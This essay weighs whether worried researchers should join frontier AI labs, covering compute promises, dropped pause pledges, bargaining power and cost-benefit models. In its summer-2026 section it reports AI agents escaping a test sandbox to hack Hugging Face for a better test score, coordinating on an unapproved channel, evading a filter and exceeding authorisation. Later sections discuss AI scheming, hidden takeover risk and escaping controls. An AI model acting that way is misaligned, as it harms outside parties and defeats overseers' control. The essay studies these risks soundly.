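On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced the team led by Sutskever and Leike in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), and promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date. The promise was looser than it sounded, because the computing power was for aligning superintelligence over the next four years, and OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute to that work.

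The team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it had received nothing close to that share. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026, put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

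One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, or 5 per cent in each, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, the promise would be hard to break before the final year. The 20 per cent was also a share of the computing power that OpenAI had in July 2023, so it would become a smaller part of the total as the company grew. If capacity tripled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be about 7 per cent of the total after one year and about 2 per cent after two.

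One of Shlegeris's commenters used this history to argue that 3 per cent for the ten was far too generous, since it was probably more than OpenAI had promised its own celebrated team. Whether it was more depends on how fast a company's computing capacity grows and on what OpenAI meant by its promise. If the computing power of July 2023 is counted as 100 units a year and capacity doubles annually, 3 per cent of capacity comes to 45 units over four years. The promise, a share of the July 2023 level, comes to 80 units if OpenAI meant 20 per cent in each year, and to 20 if it meant 5 per cent in each. If capacity triples annually, 3 per cent comes to 120 units, which is more than the promise on either reading.

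The amount the team received also fits Shah's side of the dispute better. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023, so a team of 25 was about 3 per cent of the staff. If the team got 1 to 2 per cent of the computing power, that was between a third and two-thirds of its share of the headcount. Shah had multiplied the headcount share by 0.3. The comparison is rough because many of the 770 weren't researchers, and counting only researchers would make the team's treatment look worse.

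The team had better conditions than the ten would have: a public promise from the company, more than twice as many people, and an OpenAI co-founder, Sutskever, in charge. According to Kahn's sources, he was the only member with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. He never returned to work after he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after that, while another said it had troubled the team from the start. In either case, the team's computing budget depended heavily on Sutskever's relations with his colleagues.

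The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said a lack of computing power had blocked its more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned two days after Sutskever's departure and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind". In his last public message to OpenAI's employees, which Goldman (2024) reproduced, he asked those who stayed to change the company's culture and told them he was counting on them. Several more researchers left within months, and Fortune named eight, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

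According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI defended the reorganisation by saying it had moved the researchers into its main research division so that they would no longer work in isolation. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model may hear about problems sooner and get her methods adopted more easily. But she no longer belongs to a team with its own budget, and Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

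### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

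The argument for the change is that a careful lab that stops alone gives the lead to less careful labs, which would welcome its exit and might recruit some of its staff. Anthropic could then do nothing about how others built the most dangerous systems. But a condition of this sort will seldom allow a pause, and if every lab reasons the same way, none will stop. Leads have usually lasted only weeks, and a lab can't easily know how far ahead it is when its rivals keep their best models secret.

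Anthropic probably has more staff of the kind the sixth premise describes than any other leading lab, and they did not keep the pledge in place. Management may not have overruled them, since some may have thought the old promise unwise, as Karnofsky's doubts about fixed capability limits suggest. If so, the new policy reflects the influence of worried employees. The change is still a warning to anyone who joins a lab because of a written commitment, since the company can rewrite it before it is due.

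### The summer of 2026

The months from July to September 2026 were the closest thing so far to a rehearsal for the critical period. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security problems got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for a way to do well on the test. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

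Hugging Face disclosed a break-in at the company on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

This supports one part of Shlegeris's case, because reading agents' records is the sort of measure that needs few resources and that ten people might manage. It wouldn't have required 3 per cent of OpenAI's computing power. If 700 of 1,200 agents took part, someone who read the records of five randomly chosen agents had about a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one that did. She would also have had to read them over that weekend, understand them and reach somebody who could stop the test.

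At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. A series of pauses followed at both companies.

| Made public | What the company stopped | What had gone wrong | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: internal work with GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stronger controls | OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached its "critical" level of capability | OpenAI confirmed that level for cyber-attacks on 1 September |
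| 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI started its largest planned run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September |
| 31 August | Anthropic: outside cyber-security tests, and for several weeks its riskier training environments | The breaches in its own tests | Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident on 9 September |
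| 25 September | OpenAI: all other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | An agent had got past an internet filter, and others had probed US government sites | OpenAI said it would resume only with additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do | GPT-6.2 Astra was available by early December |

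The dates and details come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and reporting by Axios, Reuters and the Associated Press. Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India traced it to the agent that got past the filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it with the government sites.

That summer, OpenAI interrupted important training for the sake of safety at least twice, and Anthropic did so six months after giving up its pledge. A sceptic could previously have doubted that a leading lab would ever do this. The interruptions were a real sacrifice for companies that compete by the week, but they were brief. The August pause lasted two weeks, or about 4 per cent of OpenAI's training time for that kind of work over a year, and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared within about two months of the date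 planned for its shelved predecessor. METR's later report on Anthropic's acceleration contains no sign that the summer's events slowed the company for long.

### Who caused the pauses

There is no public account of who inside either company proposed stopping. Some staff were certainly alarmed. Many had signed the July letter, and Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* described Roon, an OpenAI researcher with a popular Twitter account, as seeming spooked. These employees may have pressed for the pauses in meetings, but their public worry is weak evidence of what their managers decided or why.

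Outside pressure could explain much of what OpenAI did, without any influence from inside staff. Its agents had attacked another company, which had already made the attack public. METR and Redwood Research were investigating. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into several labs before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach. A company in that position might well have stopped training for two weeks because its lawyers insisted, even if nobody on its staff had ever heard of misalignment.

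Suppose outside pressure alone gave an 80 per cent chance of the August pause, and inside staff raised that to 90. The staff would deserve credit for a tenth of a pause. If outside pressure gave only a 20 per cent chance and they raised it to 90, they would deserve credit for seven-tenths, though outsiders would have seen the same pause in both cases.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of the value of inside staff. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model failed OpenAI's own tests before the public had used it. Somebody had to write those tests, run them and report a result that was bad for the company. Without that work, managers would have had no reason to cancel the release, however frightened they were after July. Even here, the company had a commercial motive, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and regulators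 were watching.

A clearer test of the sixth premise would be a costly decision about a danger that customers wouldn't notice and outsiders didn't know about. For example, a lab might hold back a model for three months because its safety team found signs that the model was hiding its aims, even though it behaved perfectly for users. No lab has publicly done this.

The pauses also leave open whether labs would turn their AI workers to alignment. A lab that stops training for two weeks to repair its test environments makes a badly needed improvement to its security, but it can then resume with the same division of labour. In the autumn, the companies agreed mainly to more scrutiny, through embedded evaluators and a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Neither commits a lab to devoting a particular share of its computing power to alignment research.

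### The threat to resign

When persuasion fails, employees can threaten to leave. The threat worked against OpenAI's board in November 2023. It depends on the company losing something it can't easily replace. A lab has a financial reason to accept a demand if

q × L > D

where D is what the demand would cost the lab, L is what the lab would lose if the employees left, and q is the probability that they really would leave if it refused. Suppose twenty safety researchers ask for a delay that would cost $40 million, their departure would cost $100 million in lost work and recruitment, and managers think it is 50 per cent likely. The expected loss is $50 million, so the lab agrees to the delay. If AI systems can later do 60 per cent of what the researchers do, their departure costs only $40 million, the expected loss falls to $20 million, and the same request fails.

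In early 2026 some observers predicted that safety staff would lose their influence in about twelve months. They expected AI to take over much of the work of junior safety researchers, and they thought that once the labs had listed their shares, investors would treat any safety measure that delayed a product as a cost. The twelve-month deadline is a guess. In August, AI agents beat human ideas on seven alignment faults, which fits the first expectation, though the agents needed tests that people had built.

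Cross-company solidarity has a mixed record too. The petition supporting Anthropic's limits on military AI was about a simple moral issue and had a clear opponent. The US government still designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI got the contract. It would be much harder to organise hundreds of people around the share of computing power that goes to a research method most of them have never used.

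Some people think that safety researchers never had much bargaining power. On this view, labs pay for safety research largely because their best capabilities researchers care about it and might leave without it, and the people labs most fear losing are those who know how to train the next model. If that is right, automating safety work does little to reduce the staff's bargaining power. The larger loss would come when AI can replace the star capabilities researchers, because the company would then need very little from any of its staff. Until then, a worried employee could achieve more by persuading three of those researchers than by threatening to resign herself.

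At a careless company, the threat to leave could backfire, because managers might be glad to see the ten go. Shlegeris's scenario depends on the ten being more trouble to fire than to tolerate, and that becomes less true as AI takes over their other duties.

The same systems would let a small team do much more. If a lab runs 100,000 agents and the ten control 0.3 per cent of the computing power, they could direct about 300 agents, which might be enough to read every record that other teams' agents leave. But the lab could take those 300 away at the next quarterly budget, as OpenAI refused chips to a team despite a public promise. Staff who expect to need computing power in the critical period would therefore do well to ask for it while their departure would still hurt the lab. They could ask for a stated number of chips each quarter, and for an outside evaluator with permission to report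 whether they received them.

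## What the argument asks a pessimist to believe

A safety team gains little from chips and a fair hearing if nothing it could do in the critical period would work. Many pessimists believe something close to this, and they are the most important people to persuade, because optimists already have ordinary reasons to take the job. Pessimists who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about what will cause it, and which of the seven premises they can accept depends largely on the cause they expect.

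### Three kinds of pessimist

A late-work pessimist expects alignment to fail but thinks work in the critical period could make failure less likely. She might put the chance of catastrophe at 70 per cent and believe a well-run final year would lower it to 60. Greenblatt argued along these lines in the discussion under Joe Rogero's *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* (2025). He claimed that more effort would substantially reduce the risk, but not that a substantial effort by the leading company would make the situation safe.

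A halt pessimist thinks that only stopping development can help. Rogero, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes close to this view. Several software engineers have asked him whether to work at a frontier lab, and he always says no. He thinks the labs mainly produce research that hastens superhuman machines, that none of them is on track to solve the hard parts of alignment, and that most of their safety work enables or excuses further scaling. A milder version holds that the obstacle is political. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the AI professor Stuart Russell thinks that people could build safe, aligned AI but won't without regulation.

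A theory pessimist thinks alignment requires conceptual advances that a rushed period can't supply. In a comment on Rogero's post, Lermen compared the problem to an excavation. If there is only sand, AI systems can help to clear it, but if there is bedrock underneath, no amount of human-level AI labour will get through. He thinks bedrock is more likely. One of his examples is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, which he says nobody knows how to guarantee.

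Rogero supports many forms of alignment research, including much of the work on what happens inside models, although he expects most of it to fail.

| Premise | Late-work pessimist | Halt pessimist | Theory pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The decisive work comes late | Can accept | Rejects: the decisive event is a political decision | Rejects: the ideas need years |
| 2. AI does much of it and people still matter | Can accept | Doubts that AI able to do it would be safe to use | Accepts for experiments but not for theory |
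| 3. It happens inside the leading lab | Can accept, at least in part | Rejects | Rejects: theory needs little computing power |
| 4. She can be there in time | Depends on her career | Depends on her career | Depends on her career |
| 5. Her aims survive | Depends on her and the lab | Depends on her and the lab | Depends on her and the lab |
| 6. A few people can change what the lab does | Can accept | Accepts only if they help to bring about a halt | Can accept, but thinks the changes miss the main problem |
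| 7. The benefit exceeds the harm | Depends on the amounts | Rejects | Usually rejects, because haste uses up the time that theory needs |

Only the late-work pessimist can accept all seven. The other two might still find a different reason to work at a lab, such as gathering evidence of danger.

### Whether AI can help without rebelling

Much of the disagreement among pessimists is about the second premise. Greenblatt had imagined AI systems that outdo the best human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy, and are aligned well enough to try hard even at tasks that people can't easily check. Rogero thought the idea made no sense even as a thought experiment, because systems that capable might be able to take over the world, and any AI smart enough to solve alignment would probably also wonder why it should. It would also come to understand its own motives, so a lab couldn't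 count on it not to notice that its goals differed from ours.

Greenblatt agreed that such systems would be a serious threat, would be hard to control while doing productive work, and would often understand their own drives. But he had never meant to rely on misaligned systems that failed to notice their misalignment. He thinks that AI at this level is reasonably likely not to scheme against people, possibly even without a major advance in how labs steer it, and that dedicated effort could make this more likely.

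Rogero replied that if people knew how to build a powerful AI without misaligned goals, they wouldn't need an AI to solve alignment for them. Greenblatt answered that it may be much easier to align a system just capable enough to take over alignment research than one far beyond human ability.

They turned out to mean different things by "align". Rogero meant an AI that steers entirely towards human values and would still do so after reflecting on them. Greenblatt meant one that robustly does what its developers intend when they leave safety research to it, which he considers a much weaker requirement. Shlegeris also raised the possibility that a lab could get useful work out of AI systems that know they are misaligned. Rogero suspects that any AI able to solve alignment could also escape the controls this would require.

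Greenblatt's weaker requirement makes the late-work position coherent, because a lab doesn't have to solve the whole problem before AI can help with the rest. Whether a lab can meet even that requirement in time is still unknown, and Greenblatt said it would probably be hard.

His answer also does little to reassure a theory pessimist, because an AI could faithfully do what its developers intended and still lack the idea that alignment needs. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* adds that people don't know how to tell whether the work is succeeding, and that judging this gets harder as they hand more of the work to AI. So even someone who expects alignment to take only routine work has some reason to worry about a rushed period, because those doing the work may not be able to tell when they have finished.

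### How much the estimate of doom should matter

Todd explained disagreements over lab jobs by people's different estimates of how likely doom is. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said supporters of lab work believe both that nobody can really stop the technology and that humanity will probably get through. A pessimist could easily hold the first belief without the second, and would then have some reason to apply.

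A simple model shows how much the estimate matters by itself. It isn't one that Todd or his critics use, and its inputs are invented. Probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent are hard to move, so the model measures the effect of a person's work in log-odds. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the log-odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

and work that lowers L by a small amount δ reduces the chance of catastrophe by about

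δ × p × (1 − p)

The table shows the effect of a shift of 0.01, assuming that a catastrophe would kill everyone.

| Chance of catastrophe | Reduction in percentage points | Expected lives saved out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 7.2 million |
| 50% | 0.25 | 20 million |
| 90% | 0.09 | 7.2 million |
| 99% | 0.01 | 800,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 80,000 |

In the model, the same shift is worth as much to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent as to someone who puts it at 10, and about one-ninth as much to someone who puts it at 99. Saving 800,000 lives would still be an extraordinary achievement for one career. Transformer notes that Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. The shift is worth only about twice as much at his estimate as at 90 per cent. That difference is too small to explain why one person runs a lab and another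 thinks nobody should work there.

### The acceleration cost

Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) describes several ways a safety job can make things worse. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products. A researcher who studies a dangerous capability may give colleagues the idea of building it. Managers can reassign her to work she never agreed to do, and dismiss her if she refuses. Her presence also helps the lab look serious about safety when it recruits idealistic staff, lobbies politicians and advertises to customers.

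The usual example of the first problem is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a lab trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make models do what people want, and it also made chatbots far easier to sell. Todd accepts that safety research sometimes speeds up AI in this way, but he would still rather have the research because he expects development to go very fast either way.

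Safety work can also do harm by making a dangerous system fit to sell. *When is AI safety research harmful?* points out that companies don't deploy products with obvious catastrophic failures, since nobody will buy a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. A lab might have a model that makes a damaging mistake in one task out of twenty and also has a 1 per cent chance of secretly planning a takeover. Customers won't accept the mistakes, so the lab doesn't release the model. If a safety team fixes the mistakes but leaves the takeover risk in place, the lab releases the model and exposes the world to that risk.

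The model can include these harms as a second shift, ε, which raises the log-odds. If q is the chance that she will be present, uncaptured and heeded when her work matters, the job reduces the chance of catastrophe by about

(qδ − ε) × p × (1 − p)

Unless the pessimist is completely certain, p × (1 − p) is positive, so it can't change the sign of the result. Joining helps if qδ is greater than ε and does harm if qδ is smaller, whatever she thinks the chance of doom is.

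The tenure model gave a 31 per cent chance that she would still be at the lab with her original aims, and an illustrative 50 per cent chance that it would be the right lab. If we guess that the lab would listen to her 30 per cent of the time, q is 0.31 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 5 per cent. The good she would do if everything went well must then be more than 21 times the harm. If she expects the critical period to come between six months and four years from now and is 80 per cent sure of the lab, q rises to about 14 per cent and the good need only be about seven times the harm.

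There is some evidence that labs listen to their employees. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI made clarifications and commitments after employees raised concerns about its political activities. But the company probably gave up much less by doing so than it would by holding back a model, so 30 per cent may be too high for the decisions that matter most.

A multiple of 21 may still be achievable, because one person's work may bring dangerous AI forward very little. If a lab sets the pace and has 1,000 researchers who contribute equally to its progress, each brings dangerous AI forward by about 26 hours over three years. A safety researcher who contributes a tenth as much brings it forward by 2.6 hours. If a whole extra year of preparation would lower the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.5, enough to take the chance from 50 to 38 per cent, then losing 2.6 hours raises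 the log-odds by about 0.00015. She would need a δ 21 times as large, or about 0.003. If ten people like her could together lower the log-odds by 0.1, her share would be 0.01, about three times what she needs.

By the same arithmetic, an ordinary researcher working on capabilities would need a δ of about 0.03 and would fall well short. This matches the common advice to take only safety jobs, but 80,000 Hours said in its reply to Ellen that even a non-safety role at a lab could be the best step for some of its readers. One reason, given by another of Ellen's readers, is that a worried engineer sees more of what the lab is building than the safety team does, and her colleagues can't dismiss her worry as part of her job. In the example, these advantages would have to make her about three times as effective.

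The same reader also argued that someone else would do the work anyway. If the lab would otherwise hire a person 90 per cent as productive, she speeds it up by only a tenth of her output, which brings the 26 hours down to 2.6. The benefit of hiring her is also smaller if the other candidate worries about safety. Rogero, who had heard this argument before, said he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on him not being too good at his job.

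A reader of Rogero's advice to engineers wrote that raising the chance of success from 20 to 20.01 per cent would be an incredible accomplishment for one person. That shift, about 0.0006 in log-odds, would save about 800,000 lives in expectation, and losing eleven hours of preparation would cancel it. Nobody can measure either effect this precisely. Someone who joins a lab because of a tiny chance of doing enormous good therefore has to take equally tiny harms seriously.

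### Where the model fails

The model treats δ as independent of p, which is false for most pessimists. Someone who expects doom because careless labs will skip easy precautions can believe in a large δ, while someone who expects it because an essential theory is missing should think δ is close to zero. Ellen gives another reason for a small δ. He thinks safety researchers can't catch up by inventing general containment methods, because engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.

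Many pessimists are also unsure whether success is possible. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that nobody could align superhuman AI in the time available, and otherwise thinks success and failure are equally likely. Her overall probability of failure is 95 per cent. With that figure, the model gives a benefit of 0.0475δ, but her work can help only in the one case in ten where success is possible, so the true benefit is 0.025δ, about half as much. She can reasonably plan for that one case, provided she keeps in mind what the same plans would do in the other nine.

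In those nine cases the catastrophe happens whatever she does, and her job only brings it closer. Losing that time is a harm even if the chance of survival stays the same, but the model leaves it out. If the catastrophe comes 2.6 hours earlier, 8 billion people lose a total of about 2.4 million years of life. In the safety researcher example, the net shift in the log-odds was about 0.0003. If each survivor would live another forty years, then when p is 50 per cent this shift gains about 25 million years of life, against an expected loss of 1.2 million from the earlier date. When p is 99 per cent, the gain is about 1 million years and the expected loss is 2.4 million.

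On these numbers, joining does more harm than good once p is above about 98 per cent. Todd's diagnosis is therefore right about people who are nearly certain of doom, even if they think late work could help a little. The threshold rises towards 100 per cent if future generations count, since survival would then be worth far more than forty years per person. It also rises if an AI that turned out well would bring cures sooner.

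The model also compares the job with doing nothing, rather than with other jobs. In the example, the safety researcher's job had an expected net effect of about 0.0003, even though she would achieve 0.01 if everything went well. A job elsewhere that had an even chance of success and didn't speed up AI development would have the same expected effect if success there achieved a sixteenth as much. Pessimists can find such jobs in policy, in testing models from outside the labs, and, if they think theory is the bottleneck, in research that needs little computing power.

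When many people each decide to join a lab, they can also weaken everyone outside the labs. In a discussion of *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a commenter complained that career advice had told the most ethically motivated people that it was fine to join companies. Some of them might otherwise have accepted lower pay and less secure jobs at universities. The commenter thought this had contributed to the decline of academics as independent critics of frontier AI and as advisers to governments. If so, losing one more researcher to a lab matters more as the number of outside critics falls.

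### Carlsmith's reasons

Carlsmith agrees with much of what the critics say. He thinks the probability that AI destroys humanity's future is in double digits, and that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing or contributing to the disaster. In his view, no lab has a plan that a prudent civilisation would accept. He spent much of a year writing out the most promising plan he could find and became more pessimistic as he did so. The plan amounted to getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem, under intense commercial and political pressure, with systems that might be working against their supervisors.

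He doesn't think medical or economic benefits currently justify this risk. The only good reason he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it anyway. He would support the right kind of global ban on developing it until people understand far better how to build it safely.

He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Frontier labs are better placed than others to show the rest of the industry how to test for danger, give credible evidence of what they find, support regulation, and direct a great deal of AI labour to alignment at the right time. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that one also has to imagine what the company's staff would be doing instead.

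Rogero answers that the most reckless company sets the pace. If Anthropic's alignment researchers advised against training the next model, he thinks the company couldn't follow that advice for long, because investors would abandon it once it fell behind. The pauses of summer 2026 showed that labs can stop for a few weeks, but they didn't test whether a lab would fall behind on purpose. Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a serious commercial cost. Moving most of its AI workers to alignment would have such a cost, so his caution counts against one of the benefits he hopes for.

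He replies to people who want only a halt that someone has to use the extra time to make AI safe. He doesn't want to rely on a pause so long that nobody needs technical progress. Rogero also wants people to use the time, but outside the labs. He thinks that if outsiders produced a complete manual for alignment, the labs could probably follow it even if they had no alignment researchers. This seems optimistic, because insiders have had to adapt the safety methods developed so far, though a complete manual would be far better than anything outsiders can offer now.

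Ellen objects to treating the choice as an individual one. He argues that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending jobs at the labs, a whole community would see that it might have to start restricting the work. He would rather see less talented and more obviously untrustworthy people join the labs, because the public would then find it harder to believe that the labs were safe. 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that its published guidance already discusses the risks. Ellen answered that many people go straight from its job board to an application without reading the guidance.

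Carlsmith considered a similar argument about companies, that Anthropic should leave the race because it would want every developer to do so. He rejected it because some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't stop them. That objection applies only partly to a boycott by worried staff. A boycott doesn't have to persuade the most reckless company if it makes recruitment harder for all of them or makes politicians take the danger more seriously. Ellen also points out that staff at every leading lab can say that less careful people would otherwise be in front, and they can't all be right.

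Carlsmith's decision is also weaker evidence for the crunch-time argument than it first appears. He went to work on the document that describes how Claude should behave, which matters now, whether or not he is there in the last few months. He acknowledges that most of the danger from misalignment probably comes from AI that disobeys such a document, even a well-written one, but he thought the work was worth trying. Someone pessimistic about late work who has no comparable opening would need a different argument for joining a lab.

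Todd's answer to the dispute is to divide people's efforts, because he is uncertain which scenario will happen. He wants some people to build support for an international pause, perhaps for a year at the point when AI can start to improve itself, and others to prepare for a world in which nobody pauses. Working only on a pause would leave easy improvements undone in all the other scenarios. This division makes sense for a movement with thousands of members, but each member would still have to decide which effort to join. Todd also assumes that the two efforts don't interfere much with each other. A halt pessimist thinks they do, because every respected person who joins a lab makes it look more acceptable. Todd adds that people should be suspicious when they conclude that the best way to help the world is to join a famous, fast-growing company that pays very well.

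Rogero's opposition to lab jobs has limits too. Before he published his advice to engineers, he wrote that an article had moved him somewhat towards wanting at least a few competent, worried people at the major labs, so that the safety movement would know what was happening if secrecy increased. The main benefit he imagined was that one well-placed whistleblower could warn the public of an obvious and immediate threat. He doubted that this justified sending one more researcher to Anthropic. In the advice, he was still sympathetic to having an insider who could sound the alarm, but he thought that labs would probably reserve the most important information for senior staff, that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and that there may be no single event that outsiders would recognise as proof.
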